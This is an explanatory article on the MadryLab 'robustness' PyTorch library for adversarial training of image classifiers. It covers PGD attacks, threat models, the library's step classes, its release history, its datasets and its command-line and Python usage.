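# The MadryLab robustness library for PyTorch: design and origins

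## Adversarial training and the origins of the library

robustness is a Python package for training, evaluating and attacking image classifiers in PyTorch, an open-source framework for building neural networks. Students in Aleksander Mądry's lab at MIT released it in August 2019. Its focus is adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from images that an attack has altered so as to fool it. Mądry and four co-authors had published the method two years earlier, in the form that the package uses.

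### Adversarial examples and threat models

An image classifier maps pixel values to a label. Training adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to reduce a loss that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. An attacker can use the same method to work out how the loss changes with each pixel value instead of each weight, then nudge the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. The image can look unchanged to a person and still get the wrong label. An input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example.

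In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One adversarial gradient step on each test image reduced accuracy to 6.4%. The step could change each pixel's brightness by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which a person can see but can still easily read the digit through.

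Measuring robustness requires a definition of a "slight" change. A threat model provides one by specifying the set of changes an attacker may make. In most of the work around the library, this set contains every change δ whose size is at most ε (epsilon), measured by one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value.

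The two norms allow different changes to an image. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once, each by up to about 3% of the range. Under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, the attacker may shift a single value by up to half the range, or shift all of them equally by less than 1% each.

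Neither norm captures what a person means by "the same picture". In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues mention rotations, translations and smooth deformations as other threat models, and consider the right choice specific to the domain. A sensible ε also has an upper limit. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey. They raise this as an objection to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7.

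Standard accuracy is accuracy on unmodified images, and robust accuracy is accuracy on images changed by a specified attack. The attack must be specified because a stronger attack may find a change that fools the model where a weaker one missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the worst change in the set of allowed changes.

### The min-max objective

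Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss over pairs of an image x and its label y. Mądry and colleagues let an attacker alter the image first:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here D is the data distribution, S is the threat model and L is the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss small even under that change. If the loss stays small at the worst δ, no change in S can make the model misclassify the input, whatever search method the attacker uses.

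The trouble is the inner maximum. As a function of the pixels, a network's loss has many local peaks, and there is no practical way to find the highest one exactly. Earlier work settled for a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and corrects after each:

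$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the result back inside the allowed set. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original. The word "descent" is used by convention, although the attack climbs the loss, or equivalently descends its negative.

The evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum of the loss is experimental. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image. The runs ended at clearly different points, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, so a model robust to PGD should be robust to all such attacks. They conceded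 that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, though their restarts found none. That result is good evidence about gradient-based attacks but weaker evidence about other kinds.

Training against FGSM failed at large ε. The single step produces such a narrow range of adversarial images that the network overfits to them and has no resistance to PGD.

The outer minimization also needs justification. In adversarial training, the attack first alters each batch of images, and an ordinary gradient step on the altered images then updates the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, implies that this step reduces the min-max objective if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, but their training curves showed that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily. Adversarial training takes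 more computing time than ordinary training, because a seven-step attack needs seven extra gradient computations for every weight update.

### The 2017 recipe and its results

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. The attack started from a random point inside the allowed set and took 7 steps of size 2. Those steps add up to 14, enough to carry a pixel value from its original to the limit with some left over for changes of direction. They saw no benefit in restarting the attack within a batch, since every image gets a new random start the next time it comes round. The network was a ResNet, a common convolutional design, in a version ten times wider than the standard one. Its accuracy at ε = 8 depended on the attack:

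| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The 45.8% is the most important figure because it is the lowest in the list. The last two rows describe a much weaker attacker, who has no access to the model and must work on a substitute model. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and 40 training steps of size 0.01, the network kept 89.3% accuracy against 100-step PGD with 20 restarts.

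Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and later models have surpassed it. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces a public ranking from about 2024 in which the best model had 71.07% robust accuracy, after training on 50 million extra synthetic images.

Adversarial training also lowered standard accuracy. The same wide network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues argued that some of this loss may be unavoidable, and built a toy problem in which they could prove it. The label is +1 or −1. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a great many others are each very weakly correlated with it. A classifier that averages the weak features is almost always right. But an ℓ∞ attacker can shift each weak feature just enough to reverse its correlation with the label, so that the average strongly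 favors the wrong label. In this setting, any classifier with at least 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The proof doesn't show whether photographs behave the same way, but Tsipras and colleagues did see standard accuracy decline on real datasets as the ε used in training increased.

### From challenge code to a shared library

Along with the code for their 2017 paper, Mądry and colleagues published their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks in two repositories, mnist_challenge and cifar10_challenge, and invited others to break them. Each repository was for one dataset and one published model.

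A year later, the two repositories no longer covered all of the lab's experiments. Tsipras and colleagues took the MNIST architecture from the first and the CIFAR-10 network from the second, but for Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection, they used tensorpack, a code base from outside the lab. They trained models under both norms, with a separate ε for each dataset, and then attacked them with far larger changes than those used in training to see what the images would turn into. Images altered to attack robust models often looked like real members of another class, while those altered to attack ordinary models looked like noisy versions of the originals.

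That observation led the lab to use attacks to examine what happens inside a network. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) took the activations of a network's second-to-last layer, R(x), as its representation of an image x. Starting from one image x₁, they used PGD to search for the change δ that minimises ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂, the distance to the representation of a quite different image x₂. The resulting picture still looked like x₁ when the network was ordinary, but resembled x₂ when the network was robust.

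Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) later generated images this way in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. To generate a dog, for example, they drew random noise from a distribution fitted to photographs of dogs, then ran PGD on it to minimise the loss for the label "dog". Variants of the procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened small images and turned sketches into something like photographs. The ImageNet model used to generate the samples had a standard accuracy of only 45%.

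Code written only to train and test a defence needs substantial changes to do this. The attack loop has to accept any objective, minimise it as well as maximise it, start from noise, and work on both standard and robust models. Both 2019 papers appeared in June, and the library followed in August. Its documentation lists the code for both papers among the projects that use it, the first under a different title, *Learning Perceptually-Aligned Representations via Adversarial Robustness*.

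The students in MadryLab who wrote the library wanted "to make training, evaluating, and exploring neural networks flexible and easy", according to *robustness package*, the front page of the documentation. They say there that they use it in almost all their projects, including those without adversarial training. MadryLab's tutorial *Using robustness as a general training library* adds that the package had saved them a great deal of time on boilerplate code and on custom changes to the training process, and that making such changes simple was a primary goal.

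The suggested citation in the documentation lists four authors: Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras. Tsipras had also co-written the 2017 paper. The later README, MadryLab's *robustness*, adds Hadi Salman between Ilyas and Santurkar without giving a reason. It also lists newer projects built on the library, including a 2020 paper on whether robust ImageNet models transfer better to other tasks. Salman uploaded the models for that paper in July 2023, according to the commit history of MadryLab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023). In the version 1.0 description, MadryLab's *Tools for Robustness*, the citation's author field was blank.

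### Releases and maintenance

The lab created the GitHub repository on 21 August 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Version 1.0 appeared on PyPI, the public package index, within an hour that same morning, and a corrected 1.0.post1 followed about eight hours later, according to the PyPI record for MadryLab's *robustness package*. MadryLab's *CHANGELOG* describes the contents of the later versions, and its *Releases* page on GitHub gives their dates.

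| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 21 August 2019 | First public version |
| 1.1 | 1 November 2019 | Custom datasets from groups of ImageNet classes; cyclic learning rates; training of selected parameters only; a command-line switch for the attack's random start |
| 1.2 | 5 July 2020 | New ImageNet models; mixed-precision training; the OpenImages and Places365 datasets; custom accuracy functions; a better random start for ℓ2 attacks |
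| 1.2.1 | 6 August 2020 | BREEDS, a set of benchmarks for subpopulation shift |
| 1.2.1.post2 | 1 December 2020 | SqueezeNet architectures; a fix for PyTorch 1.7; a choice of which GPUs to train on |

The date for 1.1 may be a little late. The lab posted 1.0.post1 on GitHub only twelve minutes before 1.1, though PyPI had carried 1.0.post1 since August, so the GitHub date may just be the day someone updated the page. The last release is named 1.2.post2 in the changelog but 1.2.1.post2 on GitHub and in Anaconda's *robustness* listing, which covers a separate package channel.

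Version 1.2 matters most to anyone with old scripts because it replaced or renamed several command-line options, including those for the learning-rate schedule and for raising ε gradually during training. It also fixed a bug that could affect older results. Before 1.2, runs resumed from a checkpoint (a file of saved weights and training state) did not restore the optimizer or its schedule.

The listings show no release since December 2020. Small changes continued for a while, and the README mentions a paper from October 2021. Ecosyste.ms, which read the repository in October 2024, dates the last push to 11 January 2024. OpenTrain's page for *adversarial robustness as a prior for learned representations*, last checked on 9 May 2026, gives the same date. OpenTrain rates the maintenance as stale, found no pipeline that tests each change automatically, and warns of possible conflicts between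 dependency versions. As of October 2024, the repository had 28 open issues and the lab had not archived it. In practice the package is dormant, and a new user will probably have to install an old version of PyTorch or patch the code.

### Other toolboxes of the time

Other libraries for adversarial robustness already existed. The guide to the *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), covers eighteen attacks, from FGSM to adversarial patches and attacks on decision trees. It also covers nine defences, including adversarial training, and three detectors for identifying adversarial inputs. AdverTorch, from the company Borealis AI, was closer to the MIT package because it was also built on PyTorch. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) describes a collection of attacks, defences and robust training methods that aims to provide concise reference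 implementations and to run fast enough on GPUs for attacks to be used inside the training loop.

robustness has a much shorter menu. It is a general training library that happens to have a PGD attack built into the model object. In the lab's own example, one call to the model takes an image, a target label and the attack settings, and returns the prediction together with the adversarial example. Small objects called step classes hold the rules for each threat model. Users can replace the loss, or have the attack estimate gradients instead of computing them, but they are still running variations on one method.

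PGD alone is enough for training robust models or for the image manipulation of the 2019 papers, but it is a limited test of a new defence. A defence can block PGD merely by making gradients useless, and a different kind of attack may still succeed, so a toolbox with many attacks is a safer choice for testing. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* has also been updated for longer than the MIT library, and pepy.tech lists its version 1.20.1 as released in July 2025. *EasyRobust* (2025), a newer PyTorch library, combines the two approaches by offering training methods and models alongside PGD and AutoAttack, a standard battery of several attacks. Its paper links to the MIT repository.

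## How the library generates adversarial examples

### From the call to the adversarial image

The model object that users call, both to classify images and to attack them, is a wrapper called AttackerModel around an ordinary PyTorch network. An ℓ2 attack on a batch of images looks like this:

```python
output, im_adv = model(im, label, make_adv=True,
                       constraint='2', eps=0.5,
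                       step_size=0.1, iterations=7)
```

Because make_adv is true, AttackerModel passes the images, labels and attack settings to a second object, Attacker, which runs PGD. AttackerModel then classifies the altered images and returns them with the logits (the network's raw class scores). MadryLab's *robustness.attacker module*, the reference page for both classes, describes Attacker as an internal class that users should not call directly.

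Each iteration of the loop inside Attacker computes a loss for each image and the gradient of that loss. A step object, selected according to the constraint setting, then performs the step and the projection.

Networks usually expect normalized input, where each colour channel has the dataset's mean subtracted and is then divided by the dataset's standard deviation. The wrapper normalizes images internally, so the attack works on raw pixel values between 0 and 1, and ε has the same meaning for every dataset. If a channel's standard deviation is 0.2, a pixel change of 0.1 becomes a change of 0.5 in the network's input. Code that handles both scales is easy to get wrong. thu-ml's *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, from a different robustness library, ARES, normalizes the images when it computes the gradient but not when it computes the loss after a step.

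The default loss is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, computed against the label passed in the call. In an untargeted attack, that label is the true one, and Attacker raises the loss. In a targeted attack, the label is the class the attacker wants the model to predict, and Attacker lowers the loss. Because the step classes always add the gradient to the image, a targeted attack requires reversing the gradient's sign before the step.

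The sample targeted attack on the front page of MadryLab's documentation sometimes targets the image's correct class by mistake. It picks a target by adding a random number from 0 to 8 to the true label, modulo 10, and about one time in nine that number is 0. The sample also lacks a comma and passes make_adv without defining it, so it won't run without edits.

Attacker returns the iterate with the highest loss for each image (the lowest in a targeted attack) when use_best is on, and the last iterate when it is off. The iterate with the highest loss isn't always misclassified. For example, one iterate might give the true class a probability of 0.40 and a wrong class 0.50, while another gives the true class 0.35 and spreads the rest evenly over nine classes. Only the first is misclassified, but the second has the higher loss, so use_best keeps the second.

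Random restarts repeat the whole attack and keep the highest-loss result for each image. MadryLab describes the setting as true or false on the reference page, but as a number of restarts in the *robustness.defaults module*. Restarts help only if random_start, which is off by default, is also turned on. Otherwise, PGD on a fixed network would follow the same path each time.

Whether the network is in training or evaluation mode during the attack matters because most ResNets use batch normalization, a layer that rescales activations. In training mode, the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch and updates its stored averages, while in evaluation mode it uses the stored averages without changing them. If the attack ran in training mode, each adversarial image would therefore depend on the other images in its batch, and every attack step would change the stored averages.

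In MadryLab's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a walkthrough of the attack code, the user calls model.eval() before attacking. The documentation doesn't cover whether AttackerModel also switches to evaluation mode automatically. thu-ml's attack code, which has step classes with the same names and methods, puts the network in evaluation mode and restores training mode afterwards. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Source code for rai_toolbox.perturbations.solvers* also sets evaluation mode automatically. AttackerModel very likely does too, but calling model.eval() on a finished model makes sure it is in evaluation mode.

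By default, a plain call to the model returns a pair, the prediction and the image, while setting `with_image=False` returns only the prediction. The MadryLab walkthrough unpacks the pair, but the reference page has `out = model(x)`, which suggests that the call returns only the prediction. The reference page's example also omits the dataset that the wrapper's constructor requires, and it starts attacks without the four settings that have no default in a direct call: `constraint`, `eps`, `step_size` and `iterations`.

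### Step classes

Each threat model is a subclass of AttackerStep. When Attacker creates the step object, it supplies the original image, ε and the step size. The original image is normally the input x, but the orig_input setting can centre the allowed set on a different image from the one where the search starts. The subclass then defines up to four methods:

- `step` takes the current image and the gradient and returns the next image.
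- `project` moves an image back inside the allowed set.
- `random_perturb` makes a small random change for a random start.
- `to_image` converts other representations of an image into pixels. By default it returns its input unchanged, and it is the only optional method.

To add a threat model, a user writes a new subclass and passes it as the constraint. Nothing in the loop has to change.

For the ℓ2 norm, L2Step scales the gradient g to unit length and multiplies it by the step size α. Writing x₀ for the original image and δ for the offset from it:

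$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2 + 10^{-10}}, \qquad \delta = x' - x_0$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{clamp}\Big(x_0 + \delta\cdot\min\big(1,\ \varepsilon/\|\delta\|_2\big),\ 0,\ 1\Big)$$

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. An offset longer than ε shrinks to length ε, and a shorter one doesn't change. The clamp then replaces any pixel value below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. This never moves a value further from the original, so the result stays within ε, though it may not be the nearest allowed image to x′.

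For example, suppose an image has two pixel values, with ε = 0.5 and α = 0.1. The current offset is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, so it is already on the boundary. The gradient direction is (0.8, −0.6), at a right angle to the offset. The step gives (0.38, 0.34), whose length is about 0.510. Multiplying by 0.5/0.510 projects it to about (0.373, 0.333). The new offset is still on the boundary, but it changes the first pixel more and the second pixel less than before.

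LinfStep takes the signed gradient step of the 2017 paper and adds the clamp to [0, 1]:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g), \qquad x_{\text{new}} = \mathrm{clamp}\Big(x_0 + \mathrm{clip}(x' - x_0,\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon),\ 0,\ 1\Big)$$

If ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a step from the offset (0.08, −0.02) with gradient signs (+, −) gives (0.12, −0.06). The projection cuts the first value to the limit of 0.10 and leaves the second unchanged. It treats each pixel separately, whereas the ℓ2 projection shrinks all components together. If the first pixel's original value was 0.95, the clamp would then stop it at 1, so the pixel would change by only 0.05.

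For ℓ∞ attacks, the random start in the thu-ml version of LinfStep draws noise for each pixel uniformly between −ε and ε. For ℓ2 attacks, the projection limits each image's perturbation to length ε, but the random start in MadryLab's walkthrough applies that limit to each colour channel across the whole batch. In a batch of 128 colour images, the noise on one image therefore typically has a length of about 0.15 ε. With a single image, the noise in the three channels can have a combined length of 1.7 ε, which puts the image outside the allowed set until the first projection. MadryLab listed a better random start for ℓ2 attacks among the changes in version 1.2, so the walkthrough probably shows the older code.

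### Choosing a step size

The steps must be long enough in total to reach the best point in the allowed set, but each must be short enough to stop near it. According to the README, MadryLab set the step size to 2.5 × ε / steps for its published evaluations. With ε = 0.5 and 20 steps, each step is 0.0625 and the total is 1.25, or 2.5 times the radius of the ℓ2 ball. The attack could therefore cross the whole ball and still have half a radius left for adjustments. With 100 steps, the step size falls to 0.0125 and the total distance stays the same.

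The sample training code in the same README sets ε to 0.5, the number of steps to 20, and the step size to 1.5. This step size is 24 times the value from the evaluation rule and three times the radius of the ball. The README gives no reason for the choice.

The projection keeps such a large step within the allowed set, but the search behaves differently. From the earlier offset of (0.3, 0.4), with gradient direction (0.8, −0.6), a step of 1.5 gives (1.5, −0.5), which projects to about (0.474, −0.158). The old offset was at a right angle to the gradient direction, and the new one is only 18 degrees from it. After projection and before the clamp to [0, 1], a step of this size always ends on the boundary of the ball, within 20 degrees of the latest gradient, wherever in the ball it started.

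A step this large works well if the gradient points the same way throughout the ball. In the example, a second step would bring the offset within 5 degrees of the gradient direction. If the gradient's direction varies within the ball, the attack jumps around the boundary and may never settle on a peak, though use_best helps by keeping the best point visited. Under the ℓ∞ norm the effect would be more extreme, because a step of 2ε or more sets the offset of every pixel with a nonzero gradient to +ε or −ε, regardless of its previous value.

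A step size of 1.5 can produce useful adversarial examples for training, but it is a poor choice for evaluation because it can miss a nearby peak in the loss.

### Default settings and the 2017 recipe

MadryLab's default attack settings for training runs resemble the 2017 CIFAR-10 recipe, with two differences in how the attack starts and which iterate it returns:

| Setting | Library default | 2017 CIFAR-10 recipe |
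|---|---|---|
| Steps | 7 | 7 |
| Random start | Off | On |
| Image returned | Highest loss | Last iterate |
| Restarts | 0 | 0 |
| ε | No default | 8/255 |
| Step size | No default | 2/255 |

Without a random start, every attack begins at the unmodified image. When training reuses an image, the attack then differs only because the weights have changed or data augmentation has cropped or flipped the image. A random start adds variety and can also help the attack leave a point where the gradient is misleading.

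Keeping the best iterate, by contrast, can raise but never lower the loss of the returned image compared with taking the last one, though it requires one more pass through the network to score the final step. Neither change makes the library's attack uniformly stronger or weaker than the 2017 version. To reproduce the 2017 recipe, a user must set random-start to 1, set use-best to 0, and supply both sizes.

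In a training run, users set the number of steps with `attack-steps` and the step size with `attack-lr`. In a direct call, they use `iterations` and `step_size` instead. The default of 7 steps applies only to training and evaluation runs.

### Other steps and estimated gradients

The library has three more step classes, including an unconstrained step and a Fourier step. The unconstrained step ignores ε and performs plain gradient ascent or descent, only clamping pixel values to [0, 1]. It doesn't rescale the gradient, so a suitable step size depends on the scale of the loss. The Fourier step does the same, but its variables are coefficients that set the strengths of wave patterns across the image, instead of individual pixels. Its to_image method converts the coefficients into an image. MadryLab reports that optimizing these coefficients tends to produce nicer-looking images.

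RandomStep, introduced in version 1.2 under the constraint name random_smooth, adds random noise and needs no gradient. MadryLab recommends it for training with large amounts of noise that vary over the run. The name suggests a link to randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies an image by how a network responds to copies of it with random noise added. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves a guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian noise and reports a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, which holds against every attack with an ℓ2 change smaller than 0.5. RandomStep only supplies noise for training and doesn't compute such a guarantee.

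MadryLab's lists of available constraints don't match. The defaults module lists five, the attacker reference lists four (it omits random_smooth), and *Training and evaluating networks via command line* lists three.

Any of the gradient-based steps can also run on an estimated gradient, which is useful against a model whose outputs are visible but whose weights are not. The est_grad setting takes a radius R and a number of queries N. Attacker evaluates the loss f at N random points around the image and adds up their directions, weighted by the loss:

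$$\nabla_x f(x) \approx \sum_i f(x + R\,\delta_i)\,\delta_i$$

The random directions δᵢ come in opposite pairs. Each pair contributes the difference between the losses on the two shifted images, so any constant part of the loss cancels out. As written, the formula recovers the gradient's direction but not its size, which doesn't matter for L2Step or LinfStep because both discard the size. MadryLab's example uses R = 0.5 and N = 100. This gives 50 independent directions, enough for only a rough estimate of a gradient over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

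### Representation inversion

Attacker raises or lowers a loss that doesn't have to involve a label. MadryLab's walkthrough uses a loss without labels to invert representations. Attacker starts from noise and searches for an image x whose representation R(x), the second-to-last layer's activations, nearly matches that of a given image.

First, the user passes the original image through the model with with_latent on, which returns R(x) alongside the logits. The user then defines a custom loss, the relative distance between the current representation and the stored one, r:

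$$\ell(x) = \frac{\|R(x) - r\|_2}{\|r\|_2}$$

The call to the model is the same as for a targeted attack, with r in place of the labels. Setting targeted to true makes Attacker lower the loss, so each step brings the image's representation closer to r.

A custom loss function receives the inner network, not the AttackerModel wrapper, so the walkthrough's loss function unpacks only the logits and the representation, with no image. Unless should_normalize is off, Attacker normalizes the images before calling the loss function, so they will be normalized twice if the loss function also normalizes them.

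The loss also enables fake_relu. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its gradient is also zero for negative inputs, so the search would have no gradient to follow to activate a unit that is inactive on the starting image. A fake ReLU produces the same output but passes the gradient back unchanged.

The search starts from a mid-grey image with a little Gaussian noise and takes 10,000 ℓ2 steps of size 1 with ε = 1,000. Two CIFAR-10 images can differ by at most about 55 in ℓ2 distance, so this ε imposes no real limit, and only the clamp to [0, 1] constrains the image. A step of size 1 spread evenly over the image changes each pixel value by about 0.018, and the steps never get smaller, so use_best matters here for picking out the closest match.

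The walkthrough applies this inversion to a robust network, for which Engstrom and colleagues had found that images with similar representations also look alike. MadryLab's Fourier version starts from random Fourier coefficients and takes 1,000 steps of size 5,000, a completely different step size because the gradient is unscaled. MadryLab also shows how to run the inversion with estimated gradients by adding a single setting. With 100 queries at each of 10,000 steps, that search requires a million loss evaluations per image just to estimate the gradients.

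## Datasets, command-line and Python use, and documentation

### The DataSet class

Before any attack or training run can start, the user needs a dataset object. Each dataset in the library is a subclass of DataSet. MadryLab's *robustness.datasets module*, the reference page for these classes, lists seven required settings besides the dataset's name and path:

- `num_classes`, the number of classes
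- `mean` and `std`, the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel
- `transform_train` and `transform_test`, the operations (such as cropping and flipping) that prepare training and validation images
- `label_mapping`, which links class numbers to readable names and can be None
- `custom_class`, the ready-made class for this dataset in torchvision, PyTorch's image package, if there is one

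The make_loaders method takes a number of worker processes and a batch size, and returns two ordinary PyTorch data loaders, one for training and one for validation. There is no separate test loader, so for CIFAR-10 the validation loader returns the test images. The method can also turn off data augmentation, skip the training loader, or limit training to a subset of a given size.

The get_model method takes an architecture's name and returns a network with the right input size and number of outputs. Every subclass must supply its own version. Users rarely call it themselves, because the library's model-loading function calls it for them.

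That function also passes the dataset object to the model wrapper, mainly to supply the dataset's mean and standard deviation. MadryLab explains that the attack code uses the dataset only for these two values. Many PyTorch scripts normalize images in the data loader, which would break the attacks here. In CIFAR-10's red channel, the mean is 0.4914 and the standard deviation 0.2023, so normalization turns black (0) into −2.43 and white (1) into 2.51. The attack's clamp to [0, 1] would then raise every pixel value below the channel's mean to exactly the mean. In normalized units, an ε of 8/255 would also become 0.155 in the red channel and 0.157 in the green. The loaders therefore supply unnormalized pixel values, and anyone who adds a dataset should leave normalization out of the transforms, or the wrapper will normalize the images a second time.

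### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet

The CIFAR wrapper covers the 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. It uses the network architectures in the cifar_models folder, which are for 32 × 32 images. The ImageNet wrapper uses those in imagenet_models, which are for images of around 224 × 224. Users must download the ImageNet images themselves and arrange them in one folder per class.

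RestrictedImageNet needs only the path to that same full copy of ImageNet. It keeps the classes in nine ranges and gives each range a single label:

| Group | ImageNet classes | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 151–268 | 118 |
| Cat | 281–285 | 5 |
| Frog | 30–32 | 3 |
| Turtle | 33–37 | 5 |
| Bird | 80–100 | 21 |
| Monkey | 365–382 | 18 |
| Fish | 389–397 | 9 |
| Crab | 118–121 | 4 |
| Insect | 300–319 | 20 |

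The groups cover 203 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 118 of those are dogs. Each class has 50 validation images, so a classifier that always predicted "dog" would be right on 58% of the restricted validation set, which is a baseline for judging any accuracy on this dataset.

Tsipras and colleagues built Restricted ImageNet for their paper on robustness and accuracy, and three of the paper's five authors also wrote the library. In the tutorial *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, MadryLab explains that researchers often want images as rich as ImageNet's without the complexity of classifying them into 1,000 classes. That was very likely the motive here too. A model no longer has to tell 118 kinds of dog apart, and an attack that only changes the predicted breed no longer counts as a success. Robust accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is therefore not comparable with robust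 accuracy on the full dataset.

The library also has wrappers for CINIC-10 (the CIFAR-10 classes with downscaled ImageNet images added), Places365 (scenes), OpenImages, and A2B (pairs such as horses and zebras). CustomImageNet lets users group ImageNet classes by hand or through WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings behind ImageNet's labels. The BREEDS helpers build benchmarks in which the training and test images of a class come from different subclasses.

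### Specifying a run

The function `make_and_restore_model` builds a model from a dataset object and an architecture. The architecture can be a name, such as `'resnet50'`, or a network the user has already built. According to MadryLab's *robustness.model_utils module*, the function can also load a checkpoint, fetch torchvision's standard pretrained weights, or spread the model over several GPUs. It returns both the model and the checkpoint, so the lab's examples begin with `model, _ =`.

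Everything else about a run is a setting in one of four lists in robustness.defaults:

| List | Settings | Required |
|---|---|---|
| `TRAINING_ARGS` | 13 | `out-dir`, `adv-train` |
| `PGD_ARGS` | 8 | `constraint`, `eps`, `attack-lr` |
| `MODEL_LOADER_ARGS` | 9 | `dataset`, `arch` |
| `CONFIG_ARGS` | 3 | None |

Each entry gives a name, a type or set of choices, help text and a default. The default can be a fixed value, or a marker that the user must supply the setting or that its value depends on the dataset.

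The library fills in default settings with its own function, check_and_fill_args, although Python's standard command-line parser, argparse, can also fill in defaults. In MadryLab's *Using robustness as a general training library (Part 1)*, the students explain that they found argparse defaults too restrictive and wanted the same defaults in scripts with no command line. The function takes the user's settings, one of the lists and a dataset class. It fills in missing settings, looks up the values that depend on the dataset, and raises an error if a required setting is absent. The lab's main script applies PGD_ARGS only when the user has asked for adversarial training or evaluation, so a standard run needs no ε.

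These are the values that depend on the dataset, which MadryLab tested with a ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Epochs | Batch size | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 | 150 | 128 | 0.0005 |
| A2B | 150 | 64 | 0.0005 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 150 | 256 | 0.0001 |
| ImageNet, CustomImageNet, Places365, OpenImages | 200 | 256 | 0.0001 |

An epoch is one pass through the training set, and weight decay is a penalty that keeps the weights small. The interval between drops in the learning rate is also set per dataset, though it is 50 epochs for all eight.

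### The same run as a command and as a script

The following command trains a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5:

```bash
python -m robustness.main --dataset cifar --data /data/cifar \
    --arch resnet50 --workers 8 --adv-train 1 --constraint 2 \
    --eps 0.5 --attack-lr 0.125 --out-dir runs --exp-name l2_half
```

This script does the same from Python:

```python
from cox.store import Store
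from cox.utils import Parameters
from robustness import datasets, defaults, model_utils, train

ds = datasets.CIFAR('/data/cifar')
model, _ = model_utils.make_and_restore_model(arch='resnet50', dataset=ds)
loaders = ds.make_loaders(workers=8, batch_size=128)

args = Parameters({'out_dir': 'runs', 'adv_train': 1,
                   'constraint': '2', 'eps': 0.5,
                   'attack_lr': 0.125})
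for arg_list in (defaults.TRAINING_ARGS, defaults.PGD_ARGS):
    args = defaults.check_and_fill_args(args, arg_list, datasets.CIFAR)

train.train_model(args, model, loaders, store=Store('runs', 'l2_half'))
```

Cox is the lab's logging package, and its Parameters class only makes a dictionary's entries available as attributes. Both versions use the default 150 epochs and 7 attack steps. Seven steps of 0.125 total 1.75 times ε, the same ratio as in the 2017 recipe. MadryLab says either version needs a PyTorch installation with support for CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software.

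If a user mistypes an option on the command line, such as `--atack-steps 20`, argparse stops with an error. A misspelled key in the script's dictionary would probably go unnoticed, because check_and_fill_args would treat `attack_steps` as missing and supply the default of 7. The command also records every setting in the run's log store, which the function model_dataset_from_store can use to rebuild the model and dataset later. The short script doesn't record its settings, but the longer one in Part 1 of the lab's tutorial does, with four extra lines.

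The user can also evaluate a saved model from the command line by setting `--eval-only 1` and giving the checkpoint's path with `--resume`. To measure robust accuracy, the user adds `--adv-eval 1` and the attack settings. `--resume` also continues an interrupted run, but it restores the optimizer's state only if the user sets `--resume-optimizer 1`. That option defaults to 0, and the command-line walkthrough does not list it.

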